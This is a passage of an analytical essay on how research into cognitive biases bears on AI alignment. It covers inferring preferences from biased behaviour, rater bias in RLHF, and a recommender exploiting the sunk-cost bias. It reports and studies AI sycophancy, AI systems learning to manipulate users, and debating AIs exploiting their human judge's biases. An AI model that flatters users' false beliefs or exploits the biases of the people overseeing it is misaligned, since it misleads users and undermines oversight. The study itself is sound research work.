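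Yudkowsky also applied research on overconfidence to his own forecasts. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had asked people for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the answers to factual questions, and about 43 percent of the answers fell outside. Yudkowsky recalled once giving a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, which he now considered "complete gibberish". He told readers to watch themselves above all, and warned that people who learn about overconfidence may use it only to dismiss their opponents and so become slower to change their own minds.

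Yudkowsky was soon writing for the blog Overcoming Bias. Naked Capitalism's *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* (2007) mentioned this when it recommended the chapter to readers interested in financial risk. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the core of LessWrong, a community blog about rational thinking that also hosted much of the early discussion of AI alignment. Many people who later worked on alignment learned about biases there as faults to look for in themselves.

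The chapter's own evidence suggests this is difficult. In one experiment, a long explanation of overconfidence and feedback on their answers reduced how often people missed from 34 percent to 19 percent, but they should have missed only 2 percent of the time. In another, telling people to avoid hindsight bias when judging a legal case made practically no difference.

### Inferring goals from imperfect choices

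In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and finds behaviour that maximises it. The inverse approach appeals to alignment researchers because nobody has to write down everything people want.

The program still needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip at random:

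probability of choosing an action ∝ e^(α × expected utility of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger α means fewer slips. Under this assumption, the option a person chooses most often from the same set must be the one she values most. But the mistakes Tversky and Kahneman found were systematic. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A program could predict this person's behaviour very well and still wrongly conclude that the person values smoking.

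Their own program allows for several explanations of a person's choices at once. She may have unusual tastes or false beliefs, or may discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the two are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the day comes she takes the $100.

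In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and stops for a doughnut. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. The program can explain both walks by a preference for the café combined with hyperbolic discounting. Given three choices by one person, doughnuts twice and the café once by the long route, it assigned a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café. A program that did not model hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

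Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 percent) said she preferred the café. That is nearly an even split, so the support is weak, but it suggests that many observers don't simply count choices.

The program assumes that a person's true preference is whatever remains after removing the discounting. This is reasonable for a smoker who regrets smoking, as it was for the guests who thanked Thaler for taking away the cashews. But it is a form of preference purification and, like other forms, is weak when the person has no settled underlying preference.

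### Many explanations of one saver

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that no amount of observation can replace assumptions of this kind. They describe a person as a reward, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

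Take Ana, who keeps a 3 percent default and would also have kept a 6 percent one. Suppose an observer knows this, and even knows what she would do in every other situation. At least five explanations fit her handling of the form:

| What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Keeping the default scores 1, changing it scores 0 | Fully rational: she takes the action with the highest score |
| Keeping the default scores −1, changing it scores 0 | Fully anti-rational: she takes the action with the lowest score |
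| Nothing: both actions score 0 | She leaves the form alone whatever she wants |
| To save 8 percent | She puts off paperwork |
| Not to save 8 percent | She acts as the procrastinator in the row above would if she wanted the opposite |

The general proof is that for any behaviour, one can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward is. That planner fits every possible reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. Asking Ana does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. She may say "I meant to save more" because it is true or because it sounds responsible.

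Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue in four steps that this does not help:

1. A short program can calculate behaviour from a reward and a planner, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
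2. A short program can also build the pairs in the first three rows from the behaviour, so these are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little code, so every sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple.
4. A sensible explanation must also specify which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large they are, so it is probably longer than the first three.

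They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which these operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgments. The main conclusion does not depend on the fourth step, because the third is enough to show that an observer cannot use simplicity to determine whether Ana wants to save 8 percent or wants not to.

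People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Hausman's rule that saving for retirement is usually wise could be one such assumption.

In the economists' dispute over true preferences, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden doubted that someone like Ana has a true savings rate at all. Armstrong and Mindermann instead assume that she has a reward and prove that her behaviour alone cannot reveal it. The economists' objection is harder to answer, because a good assumption may help an observer find a hidden preference but cannot help find one that does not exist. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is more general, because it also covers obvious mistakes. For example, an observer must assume that people dislike wasting money to conclude that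 the Chicago professors did not want to overpay for parking.

An appendix to the paper comes close to treating manipulation as the exploitation of bias. It suggests that a system may be manipulating people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own reward very badly. A pre-ticked insurance box would fit this description if the traveller did not want insurance. But the theorem applies here too, so nobody could identify such manipulation from the traveller's behaviour alone.

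### Learning the biases from data

A program that relies on a wrong theory of someone's biases can do damage. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributed the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

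Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data so that nobody had to list them in advance. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They added either that the program knows the person's goals in some tasks, or that the person is close to rational. They tested these methods on twelve kinds of simulated agent looking for rewards on a grid. Some agents were rational and others were biased, and half of them also made random errors. The program inferred the rewards from an agent's behaviour and then planned its own route to collect them:

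| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the agent makes only random errors | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, knowing the goals of some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learn the biases with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The last row is to be expected given the impossibility result. With some help, learning the biases did better on average than either fixed assumption.

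Shah and colleagues were still unenthusiastic, because their neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a rational agent, the exact method earned 98 percent of the maximum, while the learned planners earned about 87 percent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. I think their results are more favourable to learning than that. The exact method did better on agents without random errors, but it failed so badly on some agents with them that it averaged only 72 percent. The bigger limitation is that the researchers programmed all the biases themselves and tested no real people.

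A bias can make a person's goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with rewards and a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the reward she prefers, so her path shows which one it is.

Researchers still rely on the assumption that people choose nearly optimally, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call "a big limitation" in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They study people who choose badly at first and improve with practice. They prove that some methods can reliably learn these people's preferences in certain settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others.

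### Asking people directly

Chatbot developers rely heavily on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict which answer the raters will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Any bias the raters share can affect these scores.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, expected that asking people directly about their values would elicit mostly fast, intuitive answers. They wanted the answers people would give after more thought, but doubted that careful reflection would simply uncover a consistent set of values. They quoted Sugden's objection to the idea of an inner rational agent.

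One method they hoped would help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. If the judge can set a bias aside once a debater points it out, she may reach better answers than she could alone. If she prefers arguments that confirm her bias, the best way to win may be to exploit it. Calo feared that firms would exploit their customers' biases, but in debate the AI systems could exploit the biases of the person whose judgment is supposed to keep them honest.

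Irving and Askell proposed studying the judges before AI systems could debate well, by having people play all the parts. They wanted to find out whether some people are reliably good judges and whether training helps. In informal trials, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The honest debater usually won, although the judge could check only one pixel. In a debate about theoretical computer science, however, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. When Irving and Askell announced the paper, they invited social scientists to apply for full-time research jobs at OpenAI.

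In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran such a test with language models as the debaters. Human judges answered questions about stories they could not read, and were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. The result is encouraging, but the questions had known answers. Biases may do more harm when there is no text to check and the judge must weigh competing values.

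### How a mild bias becomes flattery

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rater biases toward long answers and toward fluent but wrong ones, with remedies such as controlling for length and checking facts. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has received more attention. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness.

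Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies this preference. In an idealised version of RLHF, the chance of each answer changes as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot initially agrees 20 percent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60 percent of comparisons, the standard reward model gives that answer a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the chatbot agrees 27 percent of the time when β is 1, 46 percent when it is 3, and 65 percent when it is 5. The figures are invented, but they show how a slight preference among raters can make a chatbot much more likely to agree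 with a user's mistake.

If raters prefer corrections, the same process makes the chatbot less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

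Raters may sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user for reasons other than cognitive bias. Some may think agreement is kind, and others may share the user's false belief, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, though they have not tested this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the chatbot endorses a false belief, which requires software that can reliably recognise agreement.

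In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model within days of release because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

### Whether raters have preferences to report

Other researchers question whether ratings express preferences at all. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

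This shows that people's explanations of their ratings are unreliable, but not that the ratings are, because the swaps came after an ordinary system would have recorded the choice. Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 10 percent lowered their accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss errors on that scale. But the first experiment doesn't suggest that raters reverse their labels in this way. There is more direct evidence that ratings may be unreliable, since the participants agreed with the labels in an existing dataset only 56 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

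Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make much the same argument about raters that Infante and colleagues made about consumers. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing and argue that people often construct answers on the spot, especially to questions about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

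Inconsistent raters therefore do more than add random noise. But removing them may also remove people with different values, and the raters who remain may be consistently wrong. For example, someone who always prefers the longer answer would pass a consistency test. Checking whether raters agree with one another would also miss a bias they share.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how rational a rater is likely to be in each comparison and giving less weight to the less rational judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the developer has to choose the standard of rationality this requires, because it cannot be inferred from the ratings.

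Developers can also replace the raters with language models, but these have their own weaknesses. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected. But four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often if they had not written down reasons for their choice. One of these four accepted it 1.5 percent of the time with written reasons and 51.7 percent without them. When Wu instead described their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model did so about 91 percent of the time.

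## Why alignment research made little use of the nudge literature

Alignment researchers have used research on cognitive bias in several ways, but they have apparently made much less use of Thaler and Sunstein's work on nudges, or of critics of digital nudging such as Calo, Yeung, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. If this gap is real, it needs explaining, because alignment researchers and these critics worry about similar machines.

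### Whether the gap is real

Nobody seems to have counted how often alignment papers cite these authors, and even one researcher's papers can differ completely. Krueger and colleagues' 2020 paper on hidden incentives cites none of them. Krueger also co-wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which cites them all. The later paper surveys definitions of manipulation, so one would expect it to cite more widely. Two reference lists are far too few to establish a pattern for the field.

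The 2020 paper does use some psychology. Its simulated readers become more interested in the topics they see, an assumption based on the illusory truth effect (people believe a claim more readily when they have seen it before). The paper also mentions priming and confirmation bias, and one of its sources on polarisation is Wikipedia's article on confirmation bias. But it cites nothing on choice architecture, or on firms that profit from their customers' biases.

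*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) takes its account of manipulation from philosophy and does not cite Calo. Under its definition, a language system manipulates someone if she responds in a way that benefits the system because it bypassed her reasoning, gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put her under pressure. These three alternatives are the three types of definition that Noggle distinguishes.

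A response benefits the system if it improves the system's score, so the system does not have to intend anything. The definition is broad enough to cover graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and a joke that briefly misleads the listener. Kenton and colleagues accept this breadth because they would rather know about every such influence, even a helpful one.

Alignment researchers were therefore reading about manipulation, but mainly in psychology and philosophy. There were exceptions even before 2023. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote that paper, had quoted Sugden's objection to the inner rational agent in his 2019 article with Amanda Askell.

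### What two larger studies measured

Two studies from 2026 compare AI ethics with AI safety, a field that includes alignment research. Neither measures how often alignment researchers cite work on nudges.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If two groups of equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

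That 83 percent may exaggerate the separation, because many of these researchers did both kinds of work. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had matched both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers', stayed within their own group. For every 73.5 collaborations within safety, this implies 26.5 between the groups and about 56.8 within ethics:

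(73.5 + 56.8) ÷ (73.5 + 26.5 + 56.8) = 83.1 percent

This matches the published figure exactly without a third group for mixed authors, so the calculation seems either to omit them or to assign each of them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller stress that a few authors connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-authorship chains between them. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide. Chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is better evidence of distance between the communities.

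They also acknowledge that co-authorship differs from citation. A computer scientist can read Yeung without writing a paper with her. Calo and Yeung published their main articles in a law review and a social science journal, which the study did not cover. Susser presented *Invisible Influence* at one of the twelve conferences, but a year before the study's period began.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what the two fields write about. Kasirzadeh has worked in both, and earlier co-wrote the study of a recommender that polarised its simulated users. The two researchers collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and research groups. One researcher then classified each paper's risks and remedies from its title and abstract.

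Their classification lists 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and neither list includes the manipulation of users. The nearest categories are small, with 19 papers on polarisation and echo chambers, 17 on emotional dependence on AI, and 5 on sycophancy, compared with 843 on bias in automated decisions. A paper on hypernudging could have ended up under another heading, such as the design of consent forms. But manipulation may have been a minor topic in both fields, in which case few alignment papers had much reason to cite Calo or Yeung.

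The gap may also be closing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety papers has moved closer to that of ethics papers over the years. They caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change.

### An alignment paper that used both literatures

Carroll and colleagues presented their 2023 paper at a conference on equity and access in algorithms. They asked how to recognise manipulation by an AI system whose designers never meant it to manipulate anyone. They did not settle on one definition, and instead examined four features that a definition might include:

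- **Incentive:** the behaviour raises the system's score in training.
- **Intent:** the system acts as if it had planned how the behaviour would serve a goal.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what she does, believes or wants.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never learn to act on it, and an untrained system without one could still manipulate someone by luck. Developers also have to examine the training data as well as the score, because a chatbot may learn guilt trips from the novels and web pages it is trained to imitate. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

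Intent distinguishes a strategy from an accident. A recommender that is trying out videos at random might show one that misleads a viewer and keeps her watching. This raises the recommender's score, but the recommender has not yet learned to show such videos regularly. Researchers could look for intent by changing how users respond and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* later proposed a more exact condition, that an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. Carroll and colleagues stress that designers remain responsible for a system even if it has intentions in this sense.

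Carroll and colleagues took covertness largely from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. If a person knows about an influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows but does not agree, they call it coercion. Like the hidden-influence account, this has difficulty with the open guilt trip. Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether an app influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and the app's designers may not know what it is doing. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well users understand the system instead, for example by whether they can predict its behaviour.

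Deciding what counts as harm requires a baseline, and choosing one involves the same value judgements as measuring preference shifts. But a definition of manipulation that doesn't require harm covers too much. For example, it would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the program has an incentive to change what pupils believe, even though it needs that incentive to be useful.

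The paper uses the nudge literature mostly outside its analysis of incentives. It cites Thaler and Sunstein for influences that may benefit people, and Calo and Yeung mainly in a review of law and regulation. Its treatment of this material is sometimes careless. For example, it states that organ donation registrations rise when a form changes from opt-out to opt-in, which is the reverse of the actual finding.

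The review of regulation also comes closest to joining the two accounts. It discusses the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argued in 2020 that systems designed to maximise profit will inevitably manipulate consumers. This is Hanson and Kysar's argument about competing firms, applied to software. Willis also expected courts to struggle with such cases, because judges often ask whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable person, while software can aim it at one person at one moment. A firm may also create so many versions of an advertisement that it cannot monitor them all, or recover them when a court asks.

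### Why the gap arose

The best-documented explanation is that alignment researchers chose to study manipulation that nobody intended. Carroll and colleagues say they focus on this because AI systems increasingly do things their designers did not foresee. They add that deliberate manipulation with algorithms had already been studied extensively, for example by Yeung and by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Kenton and colleagues also left malicious use to others and concentrated on harm from designers' mistakes.

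This division of labour is not entirely clear-cut. Hanson and Kysar's theory does not depend on managers' intentions, and hypernudging software can find its own ways to influence people, so both are directly relevant to unintended manipulation.

Alignment researchers also expected AI systems to find weaknesses that no list of biases contains. Krueger and colleagues provide some evidence of this, writing that managing a system's incentives can discourage whole classes of strategy "without knowing their exact instantiation". One of their examples is a recommender that improves its accuracy by driving away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict, a strategy that no psychologist's list of biases would have warned a designer about.

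But they did not give this as their reason for leaving out the nudge literature, so the connection is an inference. It would also be a poor reason to ignore known biases, because a system that can discover new weaknesses can also discover known ones, and a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them.

The small measured effects of most nudges are a much less convincing explanation. This explanation is only an inference, and the timing does not fit well. The studies that sharply reduced estimates of nudges' average effect appeared in 2022. Before then, the literature reported large effects, which anyone worried about manipulative machines had good reason to quote. Even in 2023, Carroll and colleagues wrote that changing the default greatly increases organ donor registrations.

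Differences in training and venues probably mattered more. Roytburg and Miller attribute the wider divide between safety and ethics to separate conferences, funding and academic departments, though their data show only the separation in co-authorship, not its causes. Krueger's two papers fit this explanation. Three machine learning researchers wrote the 2020 paper, while Henry Ashton, who had written definitions of intent for algorithms based on criminal law, co-wrote the 2023 one. But the 2023 paper was also about defining manipulation, which would have led Krueger and his co-authors to the legal and philosophical literature anyway.

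Researchers also tend to cite work they can use. Calo proposed review boards and paid subscriptions, and Yeung criticised the law's reliance on consent, but neither explains how to train a recommender. Kenton and colleagues chose their definition partly with a remedy in mind, because developers control the score and can change what benefits the system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the remedies in safety papers are mostly technical.

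The link between this preference and alignment researchers' limited use of the nudge literature is inferred. Still, the preference and their focus on unintended manipulation together probably explain most of the gap. An article on consumer law has little obvious relevance to a paper about what a system will learn by itself, written for people who train such systems.

### Why AI ethics made little use of incentive models

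AI ethics seems to have made equally little use of alignment researchers' work on incentives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of ethics remedies has only 20 papers under designing or correcting rewards, compared with 169 under law and regulation, 153 under audits, and 290 under participatory design, in which the people a system affects help shape it.

One reason is that the main critics of digital nudging wrote before Everitt and his co-authors began using causal influence diagrams to analyse incentives in 2019. Calo published his article in 2014 and Yeung published hers in 2016, so neither could have used the method.

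Later authors could have drawn on the nudge literature. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) presented its method as a tool for both fairness and safety. It examined which facts a system has an incentive to respond to and which it has an incentive to control. For example, a lender's program might predict repayments better by responding to applicants' postcodes, even where these largely reflect race. Discrimination of this kind is a central concern of AI ethics.

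An incentive to control people matters less for many of the systems that AI ethics has studied. A loan-approval program usually makes one decision and gains nothing by changing the applicant, unlike a recommender that serves the same person every day. Because so much of AI ethics concerned automated decisions, its researchers may have had little need for a model of repeated influence, though this too is an inference.

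The fields also disagree about where a problem begins. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to the institutions and inequalities behind the system. Someone who asks whose interests an objective serves will think that a diagram that takes the company's chosen score as given leaves out where the problem begins.

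Some people in AI ethics consider talk of future catastrophe a distraction from present harms, and some engineers find the recommendations of AI ethics too vague to implement. Roytburg and Miller suggest that these tensions explain the lack of collaboration, but they did not test this.

Finally, critics of manipulation, including Hanson and Kysar, Calo, and Zuboff, already explained what firms do by their financial incentives. That explanation predicts that a company will want its customers to spend more time on its app, but not what a program will learn to do when the company rewards it for the time they spend there.

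### One recommender under both accounts

Carroll and colleagues briefly mention a case that both accounts ought to cover. A video app might steer people into a long series and benefit from the sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue something because of the time or money already spent on it. Viewers would keep watching to avoid feeling they had wasted their time, not because they were interested.

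Suppose the app has six ten-minute slots to fill. A viewer has a 50 percent chance of watching any ordinary video, so six of them bring in 30 minutes on average. A six-part series appeals to her less, and she has only a 40 percent chance of watching part one. If she watches it, she feels invested and has a 90 percent chance of watching each later part. If she doesn't, the app returns to ordinary videos. The figures are invented, and they give the series this average viewing time:

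0.4 × (10 + 5 × 9) + 0.6 × (5 × 5) = 37 minutes

Without the bias, she would watch each later part 50 percent of the time, like any other video:

0.4 × (10 + 5 × 5) + 0.6 × (5 × 5) = 29 minutes

The app therefore does better with the series only because of the sunk-cost bias, which is worth 8 minutes to it.

| | Bias-exploitation account | Incentive account |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether time already spent keeps people watching | Whether the app gains by getting people invested |
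| Whom it blames | The company, and perhaps the competition that rewards it | The developers who chose viewing time as the score |
| What it would change | The interface, what the company must disclose, or the law | The score or the training method |
| What it misses | Influences that nobody has named | Whether the influence is bad for viewers |

A researcher who suspects a bias could have the app remind a random half of viewers, after part three, that they have already watched 30 minutes. Both halves have seen the same episodes, so if more of the reminded viewers continue, the time they have spent must be part of the reason. A researcher who suspects an incentive would instead retrain the app with simulated viewers who do not care about time already spent. If the app then stops promoting the series, as expected from the figures, its strategy depended on the bias.

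The experiment on the app cannot distinguish a trap from a good story. If the series is so gripping that 90 percent of viewers want to see each new part, the app records the same viewing time as it would for a trap and has the same incentive to promote the series. The experiment on viewers can help. So can asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on the app, as Carroll and colleagues suggest.

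The accounts also have different difficulties with blame. The hidden-influence account makes it hard to say who is responsible if the software discovered the strategy by itself. Kenton and colleagues would look for a gap between what the designers intended and what they implemented. But if the company wanted people to watch for longer, there is no gap, because the app does what the company asked. Hanson and Kysar's theory better explains why the company might keep the app as it is even after learning how it works.

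To remove the bias's influence, a designer could turn off autoplay and offer a short summary of the ending. An app that still maximises viewing time might then learn to promote series whose episodes end on cliffhangers. The incentive account would address the viewing-time score, but it might not cover features that come from designers rather than from the app's training, such as a bar showing how much of the series the viewer has finished.

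Changing the score is not simple either. An app that counts only the next ten minutes would score part one at 4 minutes and an ordinary video at 5, so it would no longer draw people into the series. But some viewers will find part one through a search. For them, the next part would score 9 minutes, so the app would still recommend it to the people who already feel invested.

The redesign proposed by Everitt and colleagues would avoid this by rewarding an app for the clicks predicted from a user's original tastes. It would value each later part at 5 minutes, so the app would gain nothing from the viewer's sense of investment. But it would also give no credit for a series she came to like because it was gripping.

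Testing the app on real viewers would be the most reliable check, but companies rarely let outsiders do this because the results could embarrass them. Researchers often use simulated viewers instead, and have to decide which biases to give them. If the simulated viewers ignore time already spent, the app will show them ordinary videos and look harmless. After its release, the app could learn from real viewers that the series brings in 37 minutes. To catch this before release, the researchers would have to know about the sunk-cost bias and roughly how strong it is.
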